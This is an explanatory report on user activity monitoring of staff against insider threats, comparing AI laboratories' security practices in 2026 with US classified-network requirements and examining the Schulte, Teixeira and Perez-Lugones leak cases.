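# User activity monitoring of researchers and engineers in sensitive AI environments

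## What is user activity monitoring, and why is it discussed for AI laboratories?

User activity monitoring (UAM) means recording what an identified person does on a device or system, to detect insider threats and support investigations. An insider is anyone, such as an employee or contractor, who could misuse their authorized access. US agencies must run UAM on their classified networks, and the official definition covers keystrokes and images of the screen. Private companies can buy much the same software. UAM is discussed for AI laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models, because their staff handle files and ideas that rival firms and foreign governments would like to have. Most of those staff need that access to do their jobs.

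UAM usually supplies data to an insider-threat program, which is the team, rules and data sources an organization uses to prevent, detect and respond to harm by insiders. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024), a handbook for US agencies, lists personnel files, travel records and door-access records as other sources. The Task Force regards UAM as both software and work that analysts do. Analysts write triggers, which are rules that raise an alert when activity data meets certain conditions, then read the results and put them in context.

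### One upload, seen through five tools

Several other tools that record what happens on a company's computers are easily confused with UAM. Suppose an engineer opens a design document for a new training method, copies three paragraphs into a new file and uploads that file to a personal cloud-storage account. Each tool would then hold roughly the following records, though real products vary with their settings.

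| Tool | What it does | What it would hold after the upload |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enterprise audit | Keeps systems' own event logs (logins, file access, printing) without screen or keystroke content | The account opened the document at 14:02 and created a new file at 14:06; perhaps a connection to the storage site |
| UAM | Records what an identified person does | The same times, plus screen images, keystrokes and the pasted text, all tied to the engineer |
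| Data loss prevention (DLP) | Detects or blocks the movement of sensitive files out of the organization | An alert or a blocked upload if the text matches a rule; otherwise perhaps nothing |
| Privileged access management (PAM) | Controls who may use powerful accounts, for how long and with whose approval | Nothing, unless the engineer needed such an account to open the document |
| Productivity tracking | Measures how much or how steadily people work | Nine minutes of activity in a document editor, two in a browser |

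Enterprise audit and UAM differ most at the copying step. The list of auditable events that the Task Force reproduces covers creating, opening, changing and deleting files, writing to external drives, printing and exporting, but not copying a passage to the clipboard. An investigator with only the audit log would see that one document was opened and a different file left, and would have to infer that the second came from the first. With UAM, the investigator could look at the paragraphs on the screen. The Task Force believes that good analysis of audit logs can reproduce many facets of UAM but cannot replace it.

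File shadowing, one UAM capability, tracks a document even after it is renamed or moved. It would help if the engineer had renamed and sent the whole document. It probably helps less with three paragraphs in a new file, where the screen images and keystrokes are more useful.

Data loss prevention (DLP) focuses on data rather than on a person's activity, as user activity monitoring does. A DLP rule that matches exact wording or a "confidential" label can block an upload immediately, which recording alone cannot do. But the rule may not detect the text if an engineer paraphrases it.

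PAM matters more on a training cluster, the linked computers a laboratory uses to train its models, because engineers there often use powerful accounts. Some PAM products also offer session recording, which captures what someone typed, ran or displayed during one login so that it can be replayed.

Productivity tracking can use the same raw data as UAM, including screenshots, but employers use it to measure output rather than to detect security risks. An engineer who spends a morning copying secrets can therefore look productive.

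Vendors blur these distinctions. Syteca's sales datasheet *Protecting DoD organizations* (2025) advertises UAM and PAM in one platform but lists them as separate functions. Some US agencies instead assemble UAM from several products, including DLP and security information and event management (SIEM) systems, which collect logs from many sources in one place. Product labels are therefore a poor guide to whether a company has UAM, which depends on what the company can record and attribute to a person.

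### What there is to protect, and who can reach it

John Carlin, a former US Justice Department official, advised AI developers in Axios' 2024 article *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* to begin with an inexpensive step, an inventory of the proprietary data in their systems and who has access to it. For an AI laboratory, that inventory ranges from very large files to things people say in meetings.

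Model weights are the learned numbers that determine how an AI model behaves, and anyone who copies them can run the model, given enough computers. The people who train, test and serve the model need access to the weights, as do the administrators of the systems that store them. OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps the weights out of its main code repository and holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, according to a report that NDTV carried in November 2026.

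Many more people can read the training code. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company stored most of its code in a single main repository, or "monorepo", and that anyone with access to the code could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The monorepo was dense and confusing, which may once have deterred thieves, but this offers less protection now that AI agents can sift through that much material.

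Research findings are shared even more widely. According to the same five people, OpenAI in the past kept much of its research documentation on Slack, the workplace chat service, and GitHub, the code-hosting site. Anyone with a staff login or a seat in the room may also be able to learn about plans and conversations. US prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, used an AI tool meant for employees to look up executives' travel and hid a recorder in a conference room. He has pleaded not guilty. Monitoring on a laptop could detect searches like these but would not pick up spoken conversations.

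These assets also differ enormously in size, which affects what trace a theft leaves. A hypothetical model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes and need nearly four and a half hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. By comparison, five pages of plain text take up about 15 kilobytes.

A transfer of terabytes to an outside address should stand out in network logs, but it may not. Storing each weight at four bits instead of sixteen cuts the copy to a quarter of its size, with some loss of quality, and a patient insider could send it in pieces over weeks. Large files also move routinely inside a training cluster. Defenders can still measure the volume of data being moved, but no rule about volume will catch the theft of a 15-kilobyte design document. If an engineer photographs the document with a phone or remembers it, the company's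 systems record only that someone whose job includes reading such documents opened one.

Those few pages can be worth a lot. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, told Axios that someone who steals a chipmaker's secrets still needs further resources to build the hardware, whereas AI innovations are code that a thief can quickly repurpose. His claim holds best when the recipient already owns a large training cluster, as a rival laboratory does. It suggests that laboratories have more reason to record keystrokes and screens to protect research findings than to protect weights, which they can guard to a considerable extent by limiting access and controlling outgoing traffic. But researchers read, copy and discuss findings all day, so a trigger has to sort through a much larger volume of innocent activity.

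### What monitoring is supposed to achieve

US officials say insider-threat programs aim to deter, detect and mitigate such threats. The official definition of UAM, which the Task Force sets out in the bulletin *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM*, adds a fourth purpose, supporting authorized investigations. A system can serve one of these purposes well while failing at the others.

Monitoring works as a deterrent if the engineer never uploads the file because she knows that someone may look. Staff therefore have to know about the recording and believe that somebody reads it. Deterrence is also the hardest of the four to demonstrate, because there is no record of a theft that never happened.

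Early detection means that somebody notices the copying before the upload, or soon enough afterwards for a response to help. Besides recording, this requires a trigger that fits the behaviour and an analyst who reviews the alert in time.

A company can limit damage by stopping the upload, cutting off the account or recovering the file. Data loss prevention (DLP) software can sometimes do this without anyone suspecting the engineer. Size also matters, because a thief whose transfer of model weights is interrupted halfway has a fragment that is probably of little use, while three paragraphs of text can be sent in less than a second, which leaves little time to intervene.

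Reconstruction happens after the event, perhaps months later, when investigators want to establish what left, when, and who moved it. It needs stored records that tie each action to a person. A conviction that rests on such records is good evidence that monitoring helps with reconstruction. It provides little evidence about deterrence, and if nobody read the records for a year, it is evidence against the claim that monitoring helps with early detection.

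### The laboratories in late 2026

In the same Reuters report of November 2026, current and former insiders said staff had complained internally about security at OpenAI for years, starting before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The five sources said staff took their concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security."

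OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, told Reuters that the company is among the most targeted organizations in the world, that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions show the security program "doing its job". In response to the concern about open documentation, OpenAI said it has restricted access to sensitive work, and one of Reuters' sources agreed. Three people complained that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools such as sandboxes, the isolated environments where researchers stress-test new models, and OpenAI said it now does. Both accounts could be accurate, since the complaints are mostly about the past and OpenAI's replies are mostly about the present, but outsiders have little evidence to check either.

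A hacker from outside the company broke into OpenAI in 2023 and stole information about GPT-4, one of its models. According to OpenAI, the intruder got only into Slack channels that all staff could read. This limit is less reassuring if much of the research documentation was on Slack at the time.

The security firm Hacktron AI said that three of its researchers broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees in July 2026 and reached some internal systems, including the monorepo. An intruder using an employee's account can look like that employee in the logs, so monitoring that ties activity to an account may identify the wrong person.

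In late October a startup, Cathedral Systems, said it had hacked Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive model details. Anthropic gave a milder account, saying the data included some business contact information and basic user account records. According to KultureGeek's *OpenAI s'allie à d'anciens cyber-agents du DOGE pour renforcer sa sécurité*, Anthropic also said the intrusion did not compromise source code, weights or users' conversations with Claude.

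By then, OpenAI had begun to strengthen its security. One person told Reuters that Thibault Sottiaux, the executive in charge of securing its internal systems, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August. OpenAI's *The Defense Factory* describes a recent security sprint in which more than 250 people used the company's models to find and fix vulnerabilities. On November 2, OpenAI announced plans for another sprint, this time with Cathedral as a partner. This work targets software flaws, and it would do little to prevent misuse by an engineer who has permission to open the design document.

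AI laboratories also warn staff about spying. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint in October 2026 described OpenAI training sessions that warned employees about strangers who strike up conversations at playgrounds, eavesdroppers in cafes, and agents who offer sex or romance. The company tells staff to leave logo clothing at the office, use privacy screens on public transport and wipe whiteboards. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings. According to a New York Times investigation described in Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google*, a member of Google's security team estimated that suspected romantic approaches to staff had nearly doubled in a year. This is one person's estimate of suspected cases, and employees presumably report more of them after a year of warnings.

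Some of the stronger claims warrant caution. Randy Watt, who told the Journal that catching one person means "half a dozen" more are out there, runs a firm that sells threat assessments. Aviv Nahum, who questioned whether the laboratories' handling of insider risk is keeping up with their hiring, sells software for detecting it. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, has said he is 90% confident that spies are already inside the big laboratories. NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley* repeats this figure without supporting evidence.

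*The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. The figures come from Revelio Labs, which tracks recruitment. CzechCrunch's *Nejžádanější profese ve světě umělé inteligence* reports that Revelio's count for OpenAI rose from nine to 22. Some of the new staff will monitor their colleagues. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for such "internal risk" roles, and that OpenAI now walls off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces".

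There is much less information on what the companies record. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. OpenAI told the Journal that its security team has experience in insider risk. The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reports that OpenAI was also advertising in November for a senior security investigator, with counterintelligence as a key skill. A second-hand Chinese account of the advert, Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), adds that candidates must know DLP, SIEM and behaviour-analytics tools, the last of which flag people who depart from their usual pattern of activity. If that is right, OpenAI probably analyses activity data about its own staff in some form. These statements don't show whether either company captures keystrokes and screens or relies on event logs.

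## What must classified US networks record about their users?

Unlike the laboratories, US agencies must be able to run UAM on every classified network. At a minimum, it must have five capabilities, which range from recording keystrokes to tying each action to a specific person. Three documents developed this requirement between 2011 and 2014, each more specific than the one before.

### From an executive order to a list of capabilities

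President Barack Obama signed Executive Order 13587 in October 2011, the year after Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, leaked a large volume of classified files. The order covers every agency that operates or accesses classified computer networks, and everyone who uses those networks, including contractors. It required each agency head to set up an insider-threat program, and it created the National Insider Threat Task Force, which had a year to write binding minimum standards. The order's text, included in the task force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents*, mentions recording staff only in the phrase "user audits and monitoring".

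The National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards followed in November 2012. Four of the 26 standards concern monitoring. They require agencies to be able to monitor user activity on all classified networks, to set rules that protect the results, to get signed acknowledgements from staff, and to display warning banners. The policy still described monitoring loosely, as strategies for collecting audit data, with triggers to pick out anomalous behaviour, so an agency could have read it as a call for better event logs.

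That reading became hard to defend in February 2014, when the Committee on National Security Systems issued Directive 504 (CNSSD 504). The committee sets security rules for classified and some military systems. The directive defines UAM as the technical ability to record anything a person does, at any time, on any device that accesses US government information, and it lists five minimum capabilities. According to the National Insider Threat Task Force, the directive also applies to unclassified systems that hold information about weapons or military operations, which the 2012 standards do not require agencies to monitor.

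The definition concerns what an agency can record. The National Insider Threat Task Force describes collection as continuous but expects each program to set its own criteria for monitoring, so an agency can probably comply without storing every keystroke of every employee. The public text does not settle this. The Task Force's *NITTF Technical* page lists a September 2016 edition of CNSSD 504, with an added annex on privileged users, as the latest, but the Task Force does not release it to the public.

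*The DoD Insider Threat Program* (Department of Defense, 2024) updates the Pentagon's rules and makes the department's chief information officer responsible for user activity monitoring (UAM) standards on both classified and unclassified networks. The instruction also "incorporates and cancels" an August 2023 memo that, according to its title, stood down UAM on the Pentagon's unclassified network. Because the instruction incorporates the memo, the cancellation does not by itself mean that monitoring there has resumed.

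CNSSD 504 came up for review in 2026. President Trump signed a memorandum on the security of national security systems on June 12, according to National Law Review's *New Presidential Memorandum Imposes Sweeping Cybersecurity Requirements on National Security Systems* (2026). That memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), re-establishes the Committee with four members. It gives the Committee 90 days, until September 10, to review all its directives, and another 90, until about December 9, to rescind or harmonize the ones it selects. The Committee does not appear to have announced a decision on CNSSD 504. If it rescinded the directive without replacing it, agencies would still have to monitor their classified networks, because the memorandum leaves existing executive orders in force. They would, however, lose the official list of what monitoring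 must include.

### What each of the five capabilities adds

If an analyst with access to a report on a foreign missile wanted to get it out of the building, each monitoring capability could reveal something the others would miss.

- Keystroke monitoring records what she types. If she packs the report into an encrypted archive, the password appears on her screen as a row of dots. The keystroke log may hold the password itself, unless the agency has set the software to skip such fields, and investigators could then open the archive.
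- Full application content means the substance of emails, chats, imports and exports. If she attaches the report to an email without opening it, she types only an address and her screen shows only a file icon. The captured email contains the report.
- Screen capture shows what she reads. If she keeps page 41 open for ten minutes and copies it out by hand, she types nothing and sends nothing, but an image of page 41 survives.
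- File shadowing follows the document. If she renames the report "holiday rota", moves it through two folders and burns it to a disc three weeks later, other records may hold each event separately. File shadowing connects them into the history of one report.
- Attribution to a specific user identifies her. If six people on a night shift share one account, the other four capabilities could produce a complete recording of the theft without showing which of the six committed it.

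This list follows the National Insider Threat Task Force's technical bulletin on the directive. The Task Force's 2024 guide has the same first four items, but its fifth is the ability to set triggers. In practice, an agency needs both triggers and a way to link activity to a specific user, since an analyst can do little with an alert that doesn't identify anyone.

File shadowing is the least settled of the five. Michael Crosland, writing in Nextgov's *From trusted insider to threat* (2025), argued that the term is open to interpretation. He wants it to cover who created and changed a file, who opened it from outside its usual readership, and how that activity fits with those users' other behaviour. Crosland is an executive at DTEX Systems, a monitoring vendor, and a stricter requirement would presumably help its sales. But he has a point, because the bulletin mentions only changes of name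 and location, which leaves open whether a passage pasted into a new file still counts as the same document.

Crosland also points out that the directive makes several kinds of analysis optional, including anomaly detection, baselines of each person's normal behaviour, and pseudonymization, which hides names from analysts while they assess an alert. The minimum standards do require a central capability to analyse what agencies collect, but the Task Force accepts something as basic as a meeting where representatives of different offices bring paper files. An agency with an advanced recording system could therefore comply even if its means of analysing the recordings were rudimentary.

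### Why event logs cannot take the place of UAM

Classified systems also need enterprise audit, under a separate instruction, CNSSI 1015. According to the Task Force's guide, enterprise audit is commonly mistaken for user activity monitoring, but typical audit systems collect none of the keystrokes, screenshots, file content or file shadowing that CNSSD 504 requires.

This argument rests partly on definition, since audit falls short because the directive requires more. The guide gives no evidence on how often the extra content changes the outcome of a case. If the analyst burned 500 files to a disc, either system should record it. Records of screens and keystrokes matter most when the theft is small or when investigators need to establish intent.

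Enterprise audit and UAM also belong to different parts of an agency. The chief information officer's staff run enterprise audit, mainly to check that system controls work and that people follow policy. Many of these staff hold powerful accounts, so some of the people who could steal the most also manage the logs. Some mature insider-threat programs therefore keep some independence from the IT department. Audit can also be used where UAM software is hard to install. Agencies have had trouble deploying UAM on sensitive mission systems and on parts of their networks that support special access programs, whose secrecy rules are stricter than usual. Some have added local auditing there to make up for part of the missing monitoring.

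Most agencies use a single UAM tool. Those that use several products must be able to combine the data, apply triggers and detect anomalies as precisely as CNSSD 504 requires. So enterprise audit can be part of a compliant system, as long as another product records keystrokes and screens.

### One alert, from the device to a referral

Suppose the analyst copies 60 reports to a disc at 9:40 one evening. A UAM application on her computer, called an agent, records the copying and sends the record to a central server. The Task Force wants this information in human-readable form, ideally in near real time.

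The server then applies the program's triggers. One trigger might raise an alert when somebody copies more than 50 files to removable media after 8 p.m. Requiring all three conditions greatly reduces the number of alerts about innocent activity, but a thief who copies 49 files won't set off the trigger. More advanced programs use statistics to find triggers that perform badly. The Task Force also advises keeping the conditions secret, especially from IT staff, because anyone who knows the threshold can stay below it.

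An insider-threat analyst first checks whether the alert has an innocent explanation. The computer may have saved one file 60 times, or the reports may have been meant for public release. Some agencies have tools that show activity on a screen almost as it happens, which can help analysts check this quickly.

If the alert survives this check, the program's "hub" combines it with other records. The minimum standards give programs access to personnel files, disciplinary files, records of who entered which building, reports of foreign contacts and travel, and financial disclosures. Programs can also use sources outside the agency: border-crossing data, credit agencies and the US Treasury's reports on suspected financial crime.

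The hub can use these records to clear the analyst as well as to incriminate her. If her personnel file shows that she moved last week to a team that prepares discs for overseas posts, and her supervisor confirms the task, the hub can document the matter and close it. If border data show a foreign trip she never reported and financial data show unexplained deposits, the hub has reason to open an inquiry, although neither fact proves espionage.

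The guide's list of useful personnel records also includes mental-health records and equal-opportunity complaints. These may explain odd behaviour, but using them risks making employees look more suspicious because they sought treatment or alleged discrimination.

Program staff or trained investigators carry out the inquiry, and they must avoid tainting evidence that prosecutors may need. Agencies refer suspected espionage to the FBI under Section 811 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 1995. They send lesser matters to offices such as security, human resources or the employee assistance program. At the Pentagon, the hub must also notify a central analysis centre if an incident meets one of 13 thresholds. Examples given by the DoD Office of Inspector General in 2022 included unauthorized disclosure, terrorism, sexual assault and other violence.

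### Notice, legal review and retention

Everyone with a security clearance must sign an agreement acknowledging that their activity on any agency network, classified or unclassified, is subject to monitoring. The agreement also covers portable devices and warns that the agency could use the results against the person in criminal, security or administrative proceedings. The program must be able to verify that every cleared person has signed.

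Banners on the network repeat the warning. They state that the government owns the network, that users should expect no privacy, and that using the network means consenting to monitoring. The Justice Department's version also covers information on a computer's hard drive. Employees cannot do the job without consenting in this way. Both the agreement and the banner cover unclassified networks, where the minimum standards do not require monitoring, so employees cannot tell from the notices alone how closely they are being watched.

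Agency lawyers review triggers to make sure they comply with law and policy. The Task Force wants triggers and data sources to be "rationally related to insider threat". It also warns agencies against acquiring, keeping or sharing information that relates solely to constitutionally protected activities such as speech or religion. A trigger for bulk copying easily passes this test, while a trigger for the name of a political party should fail. The rule is harder to apply to raw recordings. Software that captures whole chats will sometimes record two colleagues talking about religion, whatever triggers are set, so compliance depends heavily on what the agency deletes.

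The Privacy Act requires an agency to publish a notice before it keeps insider-threat records that identify people. The notice describes whose records the agency holds, what they contain, how it uses them, and how people can ask to see and contest their own. Some agencies have claimed exemptions from parts of the Act, so an employee may not be able to find out what her record contains.

The National Archives sets the retention periods for all agencies in General Records Schedule 5.6. As a further safeguard for more intrusive monitoring, the Task Force suggests that programs delete sensitive information after a fixed period unless someone has linked it to an insider threat, and that keeping it longer might require a more senior official's approval.

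### Who monitors a shared network

Many agencies use classified networks that another agency runs. In those cases, no single office has both the recordings of user activity and the knowledge to interpret them. The rules assign duties by role.

| Role | Control over the network | Duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner | Owns and operates it | Install UAM across it |
| Provider | Administers it for other agencies | Install UAM and share results under a written agreement |
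| Subscriber | Uses it without administrative control | Secure a written agreement to receive results |

The agreement matters because a provider may see the analyst copy 60 reports to a disc without knowing that she has changed jobs. Her agency knows about the job change but cannot see the copying. A thorough agreement describes what the provider monitors and how it shares the results, and lets the subscriber refine triggers or request closer monitoring of a user. Some providers also give subscribers direct access to a dashboard.

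The Task Force calls network ownership "a common source of confusion". Whether an agency must run UAM depends on whether it has enough administrative control to install the software. Some agencies only supply the "pipes" that carry traffic between classified networks, and they may be unable to see the computers at either end. Their customers often assume that these agencies must also run UAM. A customer agency that makes this mistake could believe its staff are being monitored when nobody is recording their activity.

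### What auditors found

Agencies extend monitoring to all their classified networks in stages. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Minimum Standards*, a one-page chart, lists monitoring of at least one classified network at an earlier stage and of all of them by the last. An agency can therefore have a working insider-threat program and still leave most of its classified networks unmonitored.

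The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, issued a classified report on the Pentagon in April 2015 and a public version that June (GAO, 2015). The parts of the department that GAO selected had begun to build programs around the minimum standards, according to an abstract reposted by beSpacific. But the Pentagon had not analysed gaps in its program or built risk assessments into it, Defense One reported in *DOD coming up short on insider threat safeguards, GAO says* (2015). These findings are more than a decade old, and they concern management more than the number of computers that had UAM.

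GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023) found that the Energy Department, which maintains the US nuclear weapons stockpile, had still not implemented seven required measures more than eight years after setting up its insider-threat program. By then, independent reviewers had made nearly 50 findings and recommendations, and the department did not formally track its responses. Agencies must give their heads an annual report on the program, but the most recent one GAO reviewed covered 2017.

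Monitoring was among the weak points. Defense One (2023) reports that GAO described continuing concerns, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had raised earlier, about the department's monitoring of user activity on all classified networks. One department's record doesn't show how the whole government performs, but this department guards nuclear weapons secrets, so it had about as strong a reason as any agency to meet the standard.

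GAO attributed the delays to how the program was organized and funded. The program's senior official worked in the security office, while a separate counterintelligence office controlled incident analysis and response. The department had over 13,000 federal employees and more than 120,000 contractor employees, but its budget included no dedicated insider-threat funding for the contractor-run sites that develop and build nuclear weapons. The department agreed with GAO's seven recommendations and described plans to address them.

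## What did monitoring catch and miss in classified leak cases?

In three leak cases since 2016, monitoring helped investigators reconstruct the leaks much more than it helped anyone stop them. Joshua Schulte, a software engineer, took hacking tools from a CIA network that had no user activity monitoring, and the agency did not notice for about a year. Access logs recorded extensive activity by Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Air National Guard, but he kept reading classified reports for about 14 months. Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a government contractor, allegedly leaked reports for at least ten weeks before his arrest in January 2026. Monitoring may have raised the first alarm about him, though the public evidence for this is thin.

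Most of the detail comes from three documents: the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017); the *Government's Supplemental Motion in Support of Pretrial Detention* (2023), by US prosecutors in the Teixeira case; and the *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for Warrants* (2026), by Johnson, an FBI agent on the Perez-Lugones investigation. The two court filings are one-sided because prosecutors and agents write them to persuade a judge. The CIA's report was an internal review and was unusually harsh about the agency.

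| Case | Monitoring in place | First alarm | How long it had lasted | What records added afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schulte (2016–17) | No UAM or robust server audit on the development network | WikiLeaks' announcement in March 2017 | About a year since the theft | Too little to establish how much he took |
| Teixeira (2022–23) | Logs of some document access and some searches, held by two agencies | Apparently the leaked documents themselves, which the press reported in April 2023 | About 14 months | Hundreds of document views and searches, one view about a day before the document spread online |
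| Perez-Lugones (2025–26, alleged) | Records of searches, viewing, screenshots and printing | Unclear; possibly his employer's monitoring | At least ten weeks | Matches between what he printed or viewed and what a newspaper published |

### Schulte and the CIA's development network

On March 7, 2017, WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of CIA hacking tools, which it called Vault 7. The CIA's task force described the leak as the largest data loss in the agency's history and concluded that an employee had taken the material in spring 2016. The task force's report became public in heavily redacted form in June 2020 (The Washington Times, 2020). A jury convicted Schulte in July 2022, and he was later sentenced to 40 years in prison.

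The tools came from the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, whose developers worked on their own network, DevLAN. They kept source code in a Stash repository and shared documents on Confluence, a collaboration platform. DevLAN resembled an AI laboratory more closely than most classified networks do, because its users wrote code together and the valuable thing to steal was their work in progress.

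The CIA had been early to secure its main office network. But DevLAN was a "mission system", which a working unit ran for its own purposes, outside the central IT department's control. Owners of such systems could decide how, or whether, to police themselves. The center had not worked with the CIA's counterintelligence staff to install UAM, or even robust server auditing, on DevLAN.

Other weaknesses made the missing records matter more. Users shared administrator passwords, so a log of an administrator account's activity might not have identified who used it. The network had no effective controls on removable media such as USB drives. The CIA had no separate access restrictions for most of its sensitive hacking tools, and old data stayed available indefinitely, so one person could reach years of other people's work.

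The CIA task force that tried to measure the loss could only say that Schulte had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, or 11.6 million to 2.2 billion pages of text. An ordinary record of which files had left the servers would have narrowed this range a great deal, without capturing keystrokes or screenshots.

Without a record of what was taken, investigators had to work backwards from what WikiLeaks published. The most important question was whether Schulte had also taken the "Gold" folder, which held the final versions of all the tools. The task force had moderate confidence that he had not, partly because Gold was better protected than the rest. WikiLeaks was also publishing older code from Stash, even though Gold held newer versions that would have been easier to exploit. Finally, Gold's size, several terabytes, made it harder to export.

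The second reason depends on a guess about WikiLeaks, which might have been holding back its best material. The third is relevant to model weights, which can be just as large. The data's size seems to have offered some protection even on a badly defended network, but the same investigators could not rule out a total loss of 34 terabytes.

DevLAN was certified and accredited, and the task force accepted that it met every CIA requirement at the time. But national standards requiring agencies to be able to monitor users on all their classified networks were more than three years old by spring 2016. If DevLAN counted as a classified network, as its contents suggest, it fell short of those standards.

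The task force said "resource choices and cultural resistance" had delayed extending monitoring to such systems. It described a culture that had too often put creativity and collaboration ahead of security. People who worked at OpenAI have made a similar complaint, which the company disputes.

The task force wrote that UAM and server auditing "could have deterred, detected, and possibly prevented the theft". Monitoring can easily detect someone copying 180 gigabytes of source code if somebody has written a trigger for it, but prevention is rightly less certain because someone also has to respond before the drive leaves the building. Installing UAM on DevLAN would not have fixed the CIA's other problems. The task force found that the agency had failed to act in a coordinated way on warning signs about "a person or persons" with access to classified information, partly because its medical,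 personnel, security and counterintelligence offices did not communicate well with one another or with line managers. Reviews of people with powerful accounts also concentrated on the main office network, and so missed developers with extraordinary access elsewhere.

### Teixeira, who left a trail for 14 months

Teixeira's case is harder for advocates of monitoring to explain because there were records of his activity. He enlisted in 2019, received a Top Secret clearance in 2021, and did what was essentially IT support at Otis Air National Guard Base in Massachusetts. He posted classified information on the chat platform Discord and pleaded guilty in 2024.

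In July 2021 he had also signed an agreement in which he waived his expectation of privacy in Air Force communications and promised not to open any file his job didn't require.

According to the US government, he began breaking that promise in about February 2022. By April 2023 he had viewed hundreds of classified documents unrelated to his work and run hundreds of keyword searches, many of them about the war between Russia and Ukraine. He also asked his online friends what they would like to see.

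A trigger based on volume would probably have missed this. If "hundreds" means about 400 documents spread evenly over 14 months, he opened roughly one a day, far below a threshold such as 50 files in an evening. A rule that compared each document's subject with the reader's job would have been more likely to catch him, but somebody would first have to define what an IT support specialist needs to read. Such staff also sometimes open a file just to check that a system works, so an analyst who received the alert would have to ask the specialist's supervisor whether he had a work reason to open it.

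In July 2022 he made odder searches on his government computer, looking up "Ruby Ridge", the site of a deadly standoff in 1992, and mass shootings in Las Vegas, Buffalo and Uvalde. Press reports suggested that he thought the government had known about such attacks in advance. These searches, made about nine months before his arrest, showed that he was using a classified system to satisfy his curiosity, but not that he was leaking anything.

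Two agencies had useful logs of Jack Teixeira's activity. According to the FBI affidavit, which emptywheel's *The Investigation into Jack Teixeira* (2023) reproduces in part, one agency had records of certain documents he opened, including a leaked document he opened in February 2023, about a day before another Discord user reposted it. A second agency, which could monitor certain searches on its networks, found that he had searched for "leak" on April 6, the day The New York Times first reported the breach.

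The search for "leak" proves little by itself, because other people with clearances may well have searched for it out of curiosity that day. The access record is stronger evidence, particularly if the same person opened several of the leaked documents. If three leaked reports had 1,000 readers each, only a handful of people might have opened all three, and investigators could compare those names with other evidence.

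Much of the other evidence in this case came from Discord. The Associated Press' *Suspect in military documents leak appears in court* (2023) reported that billing records and interviews with other users helped the FBI identify the suspect. Government logs then tied him to the documents. He could not destroy those logs because other agencies kept them, but prosecutors said that he appeared to have deleted the Discord server, that he told another user to "delete all messages", and that agents found a smashed tablet, laptop and games console in a dumpster at his home.

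The Los Angeles Times' *National Guardsman suspected of leaking classified documents appears in court* (2023) gives two accounts of why the suspected leaker switched from typing out the text of documents to taking documents home and photographing them. The FBI believed he had become afraid that someone would notice him transcribing at work. Other Discord users said he was annoyed that people weren't taking him seriously, and that pictures were more convincing.

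Neither the FBI's account nor his online friends' account supports the case for deterrence. According to the FBI, fear of discovery led him to move the copying to his home, where no workplace system could record it, while his friends' account implies that the fear made no difference. If he took home paper copies, somebody must have printed them, so a print record was probably the last digital trace each document left before it reached Discord.

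People in his unit also had a chance to stop him. In December 2023 the Air National Guard disciplined 15 service members, from sergeants to colonels, for dereliction of duty, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023). The Guard relieved the commander of his intelligence wing and suspended others, and the Air Force gave his group's mission to other organizations. The Air Force inspector general's report described inaction by officials in the unit. This suggests that poor supervision was a large part of the failure, but the disciplinary actions don't show whether technical systems also failed, since a service can only discipline people.

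### Perez-Lugones, a possible success

Of the cases here, the Perez-Lugones case is the most likely example of monitoring raising the alarm. He had worked for government contractors since 2002, most recently as a systems engineer and administrator for a company that served a US government agency. His desk was in a secure facility for handling classified information. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Man Indicted for Unlawful Transmission and Retention* (2026) reports that a grand jury indicted him in January 2026 for unlawfully transmitting and retaining national defense information. The charges are allegations, and the account that follows is the FBI's.

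Johnson writes that on October 28, 2025, Perez-Lugones searched for and opened a Top Secret report about a foreign country. He took a screenshot, pasted it into a Word document with no classification markings, and printed it. Three days later, The Washington Post published an article quoting the report.

Copying this way would get past several tools that companies use. A DLP rule that looks for a phrase may miss it in a picture of the text, and the new document lacked the label that might have blocked it. File shadowing might not connect the two files either. However, the print job still belonged to his account.

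The way he cropped the screenshot also became evidence. The report ended with four bullet points, one of which was illegible in the cropped image, and the article quoted the other three. Investigators had to see the image to notice this. They could have gotten it from screen capture, a stored copy of the print job, or the Word document if it was still on his computer, but not from an event log that recorded only a file name and a time.

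According to the affidavit, he also printed a summary of intelligence reports on November 5, and an article quoting it appeared on November 11. He printed another report on December 4, and the Post quoted it on December 8. Any one of these matches might be a coincidence if many people had opened the same report, but several matches in one person's print history are much harder to explain that way.

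On January 7 he also allegedly took notes by hand, looking back and forth between the classified screen and a yellow notepad. He left with a page at about 10:52 a.m. and drove home. A computer would record this as an authorized user reading a report. The detail in this account suggests that a person or camera was already watching his desk. FBI agents stopped him the next day and found a classified report in a lunch box in his car.

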